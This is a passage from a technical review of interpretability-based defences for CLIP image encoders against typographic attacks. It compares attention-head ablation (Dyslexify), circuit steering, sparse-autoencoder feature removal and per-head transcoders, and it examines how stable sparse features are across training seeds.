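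When Hufe and colleagues raised α in the selected heads, the probability of the written word fell and that of the real object rose. Lowering α made the attacks more effective. These results are direct evidence about the attention weights, which are held fixed in a CLT graph, but they don't explain how a head detects text in a patch.

The heads seem to self-regulate in a similar way. When an image contains no text, they direct much of their attention to the class token. In ViT-B, Hufe and colleagues used one head's total attention to the patches to distinguish typographic images from ordinary ones, with an AUC of 0.887. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs also scored highly, and many of those contained watermarks or copyright tags. An auditor could use this head to search a collection for incidental text.

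### Switching the heads off

The defence, which Hufe and colleagues later named Dyslexify, sets the selected heads' contributions to the class token to zero. What the heads write to the patches stays the same. In the first version, published in August 2025, the selection works as follows:

1. Rank all heads by their typographic attention score.
2. Switch off the highest-ranked remaining head and measure accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images.
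3. If total accuracy has fallen by less than one percentage point, keep the head off and return to step 2. Otherwise switch it back on and stop.

This method needs labelled images but no gradient-based training. It raised ViT-B's accuracy on typographic ImageNet-100 from 46.9% to 66.5%, the 19.6-point gain reported in the paper's abstract. The abstract also reports a loss of under 1% on ordinary ImageNet-100, although ViT-G lost 1.06 points.

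A later version lets the search skip up to ten heads, so one unsuitable head doesn't end it, and also uses typographic images during selection. The table shows its results. All figures except those in the second column are percentages or changes in percentage points.

| Encoder | Heads off | Typographic ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | PAINT set | Materzyńska set | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
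| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | +12.0 | +14.5 | +31.1 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | +16.6 | +14.5 | +10.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | +15.2 | +21.8 | +26.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | +12.0 | +16.4 | +9.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | +11.9 | +21.8 | +20.0 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The gains on real notes are the most convincing because the heads were selected using pasted text. On typographic ImageNet-100, the defence recovered 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Some of the remaining loss may be due to letters covering the object.

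Hufe and colleagues also trained a Defense-Prefix for ViT-L. Dyslexify did better on RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) and on the PAINT set (76.4% against 71.8%, a difference of five photographs). Defense-Prefix did much better on the Materzyńska set (82.8% against 60.6%). In the first version, Defense-Prefix did better on most of the typographic tests, so the ranking depends on details of how the heads are chosen. A 2026 study compares these two defences with a sparse transcoder.

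Blurring the text in a picture, a simpler method, protected against pasted words better than Dyslexify did. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each picture and blurred whatever it found. Accuracy on typographic ImageNet-100 was 68.5% for ViT-B and 79.6% for ViT-G, compared with 66.8% and 68.8% for Dyslexify. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by no more than 0.3 points. Combining the two defences was generally no better than blurring alone. Blurring requires extra processing for every picture, while Dyslexify modifies the model once. Still, anyone who only wants protection from pasted words has little reason to start with attention heads or sparse features.

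Switching off the selected heads also worked on WhyLesionCLIP, the skin-lesion model whose classifier was sensitive to a red tint. On one melanoma dataset, pasted labels reduced zero-shot accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

Many chat systems that accept pictures use CLIP's patch tokens as well as its class token, and Dyslexify doesn't stop text in an image from reaching them through the patch tokens. Hufe and colleagues also didn't test attacks designed to defeat Dyslexify. They consider such tests infeasible because typographic attacks have no gradient to optimise. That seems too pessimistic, since an attacker can try many words, fonts and positions against the edited model and keep the ones that work.

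### Circuits of connections

Switching off a head removes everything it writes to the class token, including information unrelated to text. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for individual connections instead. Their method, Vi-CD, treats the encoder as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and whose edges represent what one component adds to the input of a later one. To limit the number of edges, all the heads in an attention block share one input node.

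To find a circuit for a typographic attack, they use pairs of pictures that are identical except for the added word:

1. Run the encoder on both pictures and record what every component writes.
2. In the run with the word, replace what one edge carries with its value from the run without the word.
3. If the score for the written word hardly changes, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise restore the edge and count it as part of the circuit.
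4. Continue with the next edge, keeping the earlier replacements.

For ordinary classes, the second picture has the object removed and the gap filled in. Żukowska and colleagues measure faithfulness as the accuracy that remains when only the circuit's edges carry information from the original picture. In a supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges had nearly perfect accuracy. Circuits in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 were also accurate with few edges, and they set the pruning thresholds to retain over 80% of performance. They report the size and accuracy of the typographic circuits only in a plot.

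The circuit found for a class depends partly on the images used to find it. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for the same class with different images, the overlap between two circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either) was mostly 0.6 to 0.8. For example, two circuits with 100 edges each that share 80 have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable, which is a problem for studying typographic attacks because those heads bring information about the word to the class token.

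### Steering along a typographic circuit

Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for 13 attack words chosen for their effectiveness. This selection affects how to interpret the results, because words varied widely in how well they worked. In a trial of 29 words in large letters, "orange" fooled the encoder on 56.5% of pictures and "projectile" on none.

They don't delete the circuit. For each component in it, they average the difference between its normalised activations with and without the word. This gives a direction $v$ for every patch position, which they then subtract from the component's output $h$:

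$$h' = h - s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\|v\|^2}$$

$s$ is the steering strength. With $h = (3, 2)$, $v = (2, 0)$ and $s = 1$, $c$ is 1.5 and the result is $(0, 2)$. If $h$ were $(-3, 2)$, $c$ would be negative and $h$ would stay unchanged.

The table gives average results on ImageNet, in percent. Attack success is the share of attacked pictures that the encoder classifies as the written word.

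| Text layout | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 57.0 → 55.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 39.1 → 2.8 |
| Small, repeated | 57.1 → 55.7 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 39.4 → 1.6 |
| Along the border | 57.1 → 49.9 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 39.5 → 3.1 |

The success rates are low partly because the team reports each result at the steering strength that cuts attack success by 90%. Accuracy is more informative. Steering lowers it by a little over one point with large or small text and by seven points with border text.

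The labels for the three layouts also need checking. In the trial of candidate words, "consomme" succeeded on 19.6% of pictures in large letters, 56.2% in small letters and 41.3% along the border. In the steering experiment, its success rate before steering was about 19% for all three layouts, close to the earlier rate for large letters, and the other words show the same pattern. Żukowska and colleagues may have learned the directions from three layouts but tested them all on large text. If so, the last two rows show that the directions transfer to another layout, and the defence against small and border text is still untested.

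The controls support the circuits, because steering along random edges lowered accuracy about as much as steering along the circuits did but reduced attack success far less. When the random edges came from outside the circuit, strong steering up to the middle layers made some attacks more successful.

Steering only the edges into early layers substantially reduced attack success. This is compatible with the word being detectable by probes only in the second half of the encoder, because the probes were applied to the class token, while steering also changes the patches, where the letters first appear. In the early layers, subtracting the difference between pictures with and without text may erase the letters' appearance, much as blurring does.

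The reported experiments test each circuit against its own attack word, but an attacker can choose a different one. Dyslexify is better suited to cases where the attack word is unknown, since it selects heads by their attention to text in general.

### Losing the ability to read

An encoder that ignores text can fail at tasks that depend on it, such as moderating memes. Ordinary accuracy tests such as Food-101 hardly measure this lost ability, because recognising a dish rarely requires reading.

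Hufe and colleagues tested it on IIIT5K, a benchmark of images of words, by having the encoder pick the correct word from a short list. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Before | With typographic heads off |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8 | 54.5 |

ViT-B lost more than half of its reading accuracy. With longer word lists, the five encoders lost about 9 to 20 points. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the edited models only where manipulation by text is a greater risk than losing the ability to read it.

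A larger loss of reading ability didn't come with a larger gain in robustness. ViT-L lost 30 points on IIIT5K and gained 20 on typographic ImageNet-100, while ViT-G lost 14 and gained 22. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a more selective edit might preserve more reading ability.

Defense-Prefix avoids the problem in principle, because the image vectors still contain the text. A user can add the prefix when looking for objects and leave it out when looking for words. Azuma and Matsui didn't measure word recognition, but they found some evidence that the prefix separates objects from words. When they used CLIP to guide an image generator, prompts such as "peas" and "corn" produced pictures with the word written in them. With the prefix, the pictures still showed the vegetables, but the text in them was nonsense.

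For the typographic circuits, Żukowska and colleagues use only ImageNet accuracy to measure how much steering degrades the encoder. Steering against one word might leave the encoder able to read others, which would be an advantage over switching off whole heads. Evaluating the steered ViT-B/32 on IIIT5K would test this.

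## Sparse features under typographic attack

At the last layer of ViT-B/32, where the class token already contains the word in the image, Joseph and colleagues switched off only the SAE features that respond to writing. This is a finer edit than switching off whole attention heads.

### Switching off 495 features

They found these features with the same rule they used for backgrounds and hair colour, which applies a threshold to the difference in mean activation between images with and without the cue. Here they compared ImageNet-100 photographs with copies that had a word added.

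This rule tends to miss features that respond to a single word. If the added words come evenly from the 100 class names, each appears on about 1% of the copies. A feature that responds only to "tiger", with an activation of 20, has a mean activation of 0.2 across all the copies. Joseph and colleagues used a threshold of 1, so this feature would need an activation above 100 to pass, while a feature that responds to any text needs only slightly more than 1.

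They therefore added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the direction of a selected feature. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, so a value of 0.2 is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is still a loose match, and some of the added features may have little to do with text. Joseph and colleagues don't report how many features each step added.

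After tuning both thresholds on validation images, they set 495 of the 49,152 features to zero. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. The table gives accuracy in percent on the three sets of photographs with real notes.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT set | Materzyńska set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| SAE features off | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

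### The claim to be state of the art

In their abstract, Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance against typographic attacks. Used alone, their edit beats Defense-Prefix only on the PAINT set, by about one photograph out of 110. Combining the two defences supports the claim better, but on two of the three sets the combination only ties with one of the defences used alone. Its clear gain is on the Materzyńska set, where it improves by five points, or about nine photographs.

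The comparison also includes only one other defence, Defense-Prefix, which was not the strongest on every dataset. When Azuma and Matsui introduced it, it scored 71.9% on the Materzyńska set, while the older linear map scored 77.8%.

Without a defence, ViT-B/32 scored 11 to 19 points higher in Joseph and colleagues' test than in Azuma and Matsui's, where it scored 47.2% on RTA-100, 50.0% on the PAINT set and 43.3% on the Materzyńska set. Joseph and colleagues may have used different weights or given the encoder fewer answers to choose from. Azuma and Matsui included the words on the tags among the possible answers, as well as the names of the objects. Defense-Prefix gained 13.6 points on the PAINT set in their test, compared with three points in Joseph and colleagues' test. A different setup could easily eliminate a lead of one photograph.

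Joseph and colleagues report no controls with random features or neurons for typographic attacks. The 25-point gain on the Materzyńska set is probably too large to come from random features, but this is less certain for the four-point gain on the PAINT set.

Defense-Prefix changes the class descriptions and the SAE defence changes the image encoder, so the two are easy to combine. Defense-Prefix is easier to reuse in other systems. Azuma and Matsui added it to RegionCLIP, an object detector built on CLIP, without retraining anything. On pictures with words pasted over the objects, the detection score rose from 25.0 to 41.0 out of 100 when they supplied the correct boxes around the objects, and from 11.0 to 14.4 when the detector found the boxes itself. RegionCLIP has its own fine-tuned image encoder, so an auditor would have to find the text features again to use the SAE defence there.

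### A dictionary for each attention head

Sparse features can also help auditors decide which heads to edit. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) ranks heads by how much they attend to text. But a head can attend to a patch with text and pass on something else, such as the colour of the note. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines what each head passes on.

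A dictionary trained on an attention block's output usually mixes information from several heads in one feature. Liu and colleagues prevent this with a transcoder that has a separate encoder for each head and one decoder for the whole block:

$$z = \sigma\big(\mathrm{Concat}(W_1 x_1, \dots, W_h x_h) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of head $i$ before the block combines the heads, $z$ contains the feature activations, and $\sigma$ keeps the 128 largest. Training brings $\hat{o}$ close to the block's combined output. Each feature reads from only one head, so we know which head it belongs to. In ViT-B/16, each head's output has 64 dimensions and its dictionary has 1,024 features, 16 times as many.

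Liu and colleagues trained these dictionaries on ImageNet photographs for the last 20% of layers in five OpenCLIP encoders, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The dictionaries describe the output of attention but don't explain why a head attends to a particular patch.

### Low clarity as a sign of reading

To find the heads that read text, Liu and colleagues used the clarity score from SemanticLens. For a feature $c$ whose $N$ most activating images have CLIP vectors $v_i$, the score is:

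$$\mathrm{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Suppose three photographs of ducks activate a feature, and their vectors in an invented two-dimensional space are $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The cosines of the three pairs are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.96. The sum counts each pair twice, so the score is $2 \times 2.36 / 6 \approx 0.79$. Another feature responds to a perfume bottle, a road sign and a watermarked landscape, with vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The cosines are 0, 0.60 and 0.80, so the score is about 0.47.

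Pictures that contain text often have little else in common, so features that respond to text should have low clarity. Liu and colleagues show two text features from ViT-B/16, with clarity scores of 0.23 and 0.27, and two object features with scores of 0.70 and 0.72. A head's clarity score is the average over its features.

A feature can also have low clarity simply because it is hard to interpret, as were most of the features that Dreyer and colleagues screened in ViT-L/14. A head with many such features could be mistaken for one that responds to text in images.

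The score also depends on CLIP's measure of similarity, which may be high for two pictures because they share a word. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding text to the 2,500 images they used for scoring. They then compared the heads' ranking by clarity with their ranking by actual effect, which they measured by suppressing one head at a time under attack. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings agree completely.

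With no added text, the correlation was 0.611 for ViT-B/16 and 0.280 for ViT-H/14. When the added words came from a set of only five, it fell to 0.166 and 0.000. Measuring the similarity of the same images with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, gave correlations of 0.592 and 0.284. This is direct evidence that a CLIP model can mislead an auditor who uses it to interpret another CLIP model's text features. Using varied photographs reduces the problem, as does measuring similarity with a model trained without captions.

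### Tracing a feature to the text

The second score measures whether a feature gets its information from the patches that contain text. Let $a_t$ be the class token's attention to token $t$ in one head, and $g_t$ how well the content that the head takes from this token matches the feature. The head's total contribution to the feature is $b = \sum_t a_t g_t$. Attention weights come from a softmax over raw scores $s_t$, so raising one weight lowers all the others. Differentiating through the softmax gives

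$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_t} = a_t\,(g_t - b)$$

More attention to a patch therefore strengthens the feature only if that patch matches the feature better than the weighted average does. In the invented example below, $b$ is 0.45.

| Token | Attention $a_t$ | Match $g_t$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.20 | 0.0 | −0.090 |
| Patch with the word | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.165 |
| Patch 2 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.030 |
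| Patch 3 | 0.20 | 0.1 | −0.070 |
| Patch 4 | 0.10 | 0.1 | −0.035 |

Liu and colleagues set negative gradients to zero, then average separately over the patches with text and the patches without. Here the averages are 0.165 for the one text patch and 0.030/3 = 0.010 for the other three. The normalised text attribution score is the text average divided by the sum of the two averages, 0.165/0.175, or about 0.94. A head's score is the average over its features, as with clarity.

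Each photograph is shrunk to 80% of its height or width, and a random word is printed in the strip this leaves empty, so that the location of the text is known. The photographs need no labels.

Printing scrambled characters instead of words produced almost the same ranking of heads in ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.978) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.794). The score evidently detects the appearance of writing, whether or not it means anything. In ViT-B/16, scores from a solid or blank strip predicted the heads' effects about as well as scores from text did, so some of its supposed reading heads may just respond to the edge of the picture. In ViT-H/14, scores from strips without writing predicted the effects much less well.

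Clarity and text attribution are measured differently but mostly identify the same heads. In the late layers of all five encoders, heads with high text attribution tended to have low clarity.

### Choosing the heads and suppressing them

Liu and colleagues set a threshold for each layer at the mean score of its heads plus $\beta$ standard deviations. For the clarity score, $\beta$ is −1, so if the heads in a layer have a mean clarity of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the method selects those below 0.42. For the text attribution score, $\beta$ is positive and the method selects heads above the threshold.

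This threshold is relative, so it can select heads even in a layer where no head responds to text in the image. If the scores were normally distributed, about 16% of the heads in any layer would fall more than one standard deviation below the mean.

In the selected heads, the class token then attends only to itself, which corresponds to α = 1 in the attention experiment by Hufe and colleagues. Dyslexify instead zeroes the contribution of its selected heads, so the methods differ in both the edit and the choice of heads.

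An optional firing rule suppresses a selected head only on images where it is unusually active. The size of what head $i$ writes to the class token on image $x$ is $\varphi_i(x)$. Liu and colleagues measure its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on ordinary images and suppress the head if

$$\frac{\varphi_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

With a mean of 2.0, a standard deviation of 0.4 and $\theta = 1$, the rule suppresses the head only when its output is larger than 2.4.

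They chose $\theta$ separately for each encoder and score, with values from 0.25 to 1.5. In four of the ten cases it is 0.25. If a head's output were normally distributed, it would exceed that threshold on about 40% of ordinary images, so "unusually active" overstates how rare this is. At 1.5 the share would be about 7%.

### Results on five encoders

The table gives average accuracy over the five encoders, in percent. The last column gives results on a new test set. Liu and colleagues made it by using an image-editing model to add wrong class names to 5,000 ImageNet-100 pictures, for example as neon signs, billboards or engraved plates.

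| Defence | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Materzyńska set | PAINT set | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Dyslexify, published | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
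| Clarity with firing rule | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Text attribution with firing rule | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

The choice of heads matters. When Liu and colleagues suppressed the same number of randomly chosen late heads, accuracy under attack fell on average in three encoders and rose by at most 7.9 points in the other two. Ordinary accuracy fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points.

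The gains over earlier defences come mainly from the three largest encoders. On ViT-H/14, for example, text attribution reached 75.6% on RTA-100, against Dyslexify's published 68.3%. ViT-L/14 is an exception to the overall ranking. Dyslexify's published results for that encoder are better on RTA-100 (71.0%, against 67.7% for text attribution) and the PAINT set (76.4%, against 67.3% for clarity), and Defense-Prefix was better on the Materzyńska set (77.2%, against 70.0% for clarity).

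On the PAINT set, Dyslexify's published average is also higher than both new scores. Its lead over text attribution is only three photographs across all five encoders, so the two are effectively tied. The published figures are still the fairer comparison, because the rerun did much worse on the Materzyńska set. Liu and colleagues note that the original used more data.

The results on the two small test sets are not fully comparable, so small differences between these rows mean little. On the Materzyńska set, the percentages for the new method are consistent with a total of 160 photographs, while those for the reruns of Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix are consistent with 180. On the PAINT set, the totals appear to be 110 and 103, respectively.

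The large gain on the Materzyńska set probably holds despite this problem. Without a defence, the five encoders averaged 45.6% accuracy in Liu and colleagues' tests and 51.2% in Hufe and colleagues' tests, so the 160 photographs Liu and colleagues used seem to have been harder. Choosing heads by clarity still raised accuracy by 36.8 points, compared with 19.4 for Dyslexify, although a lower starting point leaves more room to improve. The largest gain, 46.9 points, was for ViT-H/14.

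According to the abstract, the loss on ordinary images is at most 1%. This is true of the average losses, which are 1.0 point with clarity and 0.4 with text attribution. On ViT-bigG/14, however, the loss with clarity was 2.9 points in the main text and 3.3 in the detailed results, which use more of the test images. The firing rule reduced this loss to 0.4 points but also weakened the protection, lowering the clarity version's average on the Materzyńska set from 82.4% to 76.8%.

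### How much of the method is label-free

The title's "label-free" applies fully to only one of the four versions. Liu and colleagues train the dictionaries on unlabelled photographs and use a clarity threshold fixed in advance. For text attribution, they tune $\beta$ on a small set of attacked images. For the firing rule, they choose the $\theta$ that gives the highest accuracy on half of the edited pictures, which requires the correct labels.

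They test on the other half of those pictures, but both halves come from the same image-editing model, so this is a weaker test than the one on the photographs with real notes.

Clarity without the firing rule is the version that needs no labels, but it also has the large loss on ViT-bigG/14. To avoid that loss, an auditor needs some labelled attacks or a different score. The labelling requirement is modest, and Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix also need labelled images.

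### What the separate dictionaries add

Liu and colleagues argue that the single attention head is the right unit for studying how CLIP processes text in images. Their main evidence is a comparison with an ordinary transcoder, which has one encoder for all the heads and the same total number of features. They assigned each of its features to the head that contributed most to it. They also tested a version of text attribution that scores heads directly, without a dictionary.

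The rank correlations below compare each ranking with the measured effects of suppressing single heads. The gains are increases in accuracy under attack, in percentage points, from suppressing the selected heads together.

| Score and dictionary | Correlation, ViT-B/16 | Correlation, ViT-H/14 | Gain, ViT-B/16 | Gain, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text attribution, one per head | 0.569 | 0.350 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
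| Text attribution, single dictionary | 0.576 | 0.340 | 14.4 | 17.6 |
| Text attribution, no dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 | – | – |
| Clarity, one per head | 0.712 | 0.404 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Clarity, single dictionary | 0.494 | 0.116 | – | – |

The separate dictionaries bring no benefit for text attribution. The single dictionary ranks the heads about as well, leads to slightly larger gains and reconstructs the activations better. In ViT-B/16, it leaves 6.8% to 9.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.8% to 12.0% for the separate dictionaries. Using no dictionary gives a better ranking than using either.

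The separate dictionaries make a real difference to clarity. In the single dictionary, the head that contributes most to a feature typically accounts for only 10% to 14% of it, compared with 6% to 8% expected by chance. Assigning such a feature to one head therefore makes little sense, and a clarity score based on these assignments is unreliable.

So the per-head design is useful mainly to an auditor who wants to find reading heads without adding text to any image. This advantage is narrow because a short program can print words on unlabelled photographs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that simpler rankings work as well for defence alone. They did not suppress the heads chosen without a dictionary, so we don't know whether suppressing them would match the 19.1-point gain.

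Even the best ranking is far from perfect on larger encoders. Liu and colleagues took the quarter of heads with the largest measured effects and found that 83% of them were also in the top quarter by clarity in ViT-B/16, but only 46% in ViT-H/14. The defence still worked very well on ViT-H/14. Several heads may carry the same word, so suppressing just one would have little effect and measuring heads one at a time would understate their importance.

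Two examples from ViT-B/16 also show that different heads can respond to the text in different pictures. In a picture of a boar with the word "cauliflower", one head in layer 10 responded to the word. In a picture of a melon with the word "pot", that head did not respond to the word, but a head in layer 11 did. An auditor who traced only one of these pictures could miss a head that matters for the other.

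### Vision encoders in chat systems

Liu and colleagues also tried to protect the patch tokens, which Dyslexify leaves exposed. They tested Gemma-3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, three families of models that answer questions about pictures. They trained new dictionaries for each model's image encoder and zeroed the selected heads' output for every token.

Zeroing the selected heads had small effects. On the hardest questions of RIO-Bench, a benchmark with misleading text in the pictures, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 66.1% for Qwen3-VL 8B and from 46.1% to 47.5% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3. For InternVL3.5 8B it stayed at about 50%. In Gemma-3, zeroing random heads from the same layers helped just as much on the easy and medium questions. Zeroing the selected heads did better only on the hard ones, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166. Liu and colleagues therefore do not claim that their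 selection is better in these systems.

### Editing features or editing heads

Liu and colleagues use their dictionaries to help choose which heads to edit, but they edit whole heads rather than features. Joseph and colleagues edited features directly, and no published test compares the two approaches on the same encoder. Joseph and colleagues announced the release of their SAEs and code, but Liu and colleagues left the SAE defence out of their comparison, citing "code availability constraints". They also suggest that editing SAE features reaches a ceiling at about the level of Defense-Prefix. The evidence is one set of features in one layer of one encoder, which is too little to establish a ceiling.

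The closest available comparison uses two encoders of similar size. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Edit | Encoder | RTA-100 | PAINT set | Materzyńska set | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 495 SAE features off | ViT-B/32 | +6 | +4 | +25 | −0.7 |
| Heads chosen by clarity | ViT-B/16 | +9.7 | +8.2 | +40.0 | −0.4 |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | ViT-B/16 | +12.3 | +11.8 | +40.6 | −0.5 |
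| Dyslexify, published | ViT-B/16 | +12.0 | +14.5 | +31.1 | +0.6 |

The head edits did better than the feature edit on all three attack sets. In the tests by Joseph and colleagues, ViT-B/32 made fewer mistakes before the edit, so it had less room to improve. That explains only part of the difference, because the feature edit also removed a smaller share of the errors on RTA-100, about 18% compared with about 28% for editing heads chosen by text attribution.

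A likely reason is that many text features respond to particular words. Liu and colleagues scored images with 100 different words added. For 69% of the text features in layer 11 of ViT-B/16, at least five of the ten images that activated the feature most strongly had the same word on them. A list of features found with one set of words can therefore miss features that respond to other words. Suppressing an attention head avoids this problem if the head carries information about text of any kind, as the experiment with scrambled characters suggests it does.

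The same property could make feature edits more selective. In principle, an auditor could remove the features for a few attack words without impairing the encoder's ability to read other text. Whether this works is unknown, because neither Joseph and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured how well the edited encoders read. Liu and colleagues expect their edit to reduce reading ability somewhat, as Dyslexify does.

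Their per-head dictionaries would allow a direct test. An auditor could switch off only the text features in the selected heads and compare the result with suppressing the whole heads, using both RTA-100 and the word-reading benchmark IIIT5K. Liu and colleagues tried one finer edit, which used each head's average text direction to find the patches to suppress. It did not restore accuracy under attack, apparently because averaging the features for different words left little of any of them. Individual features located the text much better (AUC 0.74 to 0.92, versus 0.37 to 0.65 for the average direction), so an edit based on them may be worth trying.

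## Whether sparse features are stable, complete and better than simpler tools

A list of text features comes from one training run of one dictionary. Retraining the dictionary on the same images with only a different seed (the random number that sets its starting weights) would change some of the features. An edit to the listed features might therefore depend partly on that particular run.

### Overlap between training runs

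Researchers compare two dictionaries by matching their features one to one, choosing the pairs that make the matched directions as similar as possible overall. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) report the most direct figures for CLIP in *Beyond SAEs*. They trained dictionaries of 12,288 features on ViT-B/16 with three seeds. In a standard SAE, only about 4,000 features, a third of the total, had a mean cosine similarity above 0.7 with their matches in the other two runs.

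Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found similar overlap in language models. Two SAEs trained on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Being easy to interpret is therefore poor evidence that a feature would appear again in a second training run.

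Strongly active features are more reliable. In *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five SAEs on the output of SigLIP2, a relative of CLIP. The features with the highest energy (roughly, the highest average activation) were almost identical across runs, but the dictionaries as a whole were not. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable features in language models had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns. A watermark on 1% of the training pictures is also rare and superficial, so its feature may well be unstable too.

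### Archetypal dictionaries and shared starting points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make dictionaries for vision models more stable by keeping every direction close to real activations. Their dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where the rows of $C$ are 32,000 cluster centres of the activations, each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to one, and $\Lambda$ allows a small deviation. On DINOv2, the mean cosine similarity between paired features rose from 0.54 for an ordinary top-$k$ SAE to 0.93. The share of variance explained was almost unchanged, at 89.5% and 89.3%.

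Fel and colleagues interpret an average similarity of about 0.5 as meaning that half the concepts survive a change of seed, but it could also mean that every feature has a partner with a similarity of about 0.5.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) gives another, simpler explanation for the improvement to 0.93, which is that every archetypal run started from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. The paper repeats the comparison with DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits. The table converts its distances to mean cosine similarities.

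| Dictionary | Starting directions | Similarity after training | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | different | 0.57 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal SAE | same cluster centres | 0.76 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary SAE | same cluster centres | 0.93 | 57.0% |

An ordinary SAE whose runs shared a starting point was more stable than the archetypal one. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal dictionaries on Pythia from different starting points, and these converged more slowly than ordinary SAEs. The vision test used only one class of image, so the archetypal constraint might still help elsewhere. But when two runs start from the same directions, their final agreement is weak evidence about the encoder.

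Choi and colleagues instead changed how the dictionary computes its activations. A standard SAE estimates them in one step with a learned encoder. Their method solves a small optimisation problem for every input $x$:

$$a(x) = \arg\min_{a \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x - Wa - b\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

Here $W$ contains the feature directions, $b$ is a constant vector and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on activity. The method then recalculates the sizes of the active features without the penalty. On CLIP, this raised the number of consistent features from about 4,000 to 9,000 but required more computation.

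Their tests also show that a high stability score can be misleading. Without a penalty on similar features, the average similarity across runs was higher (0.85 instead of 0.78), but 5,564 of the features were near-duplicates.

### The same edit in a second dictionary

An auditor cares most about whether the edit has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, separately removed its partner from another run, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output:

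$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

The vector $\delta$ is the change from removing the first feature, $\delta'$ is the change from removing its partner, and the sums run over images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so a partner whose effect points in the same direction but is half as large just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Features in dictionary | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other runs |
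|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

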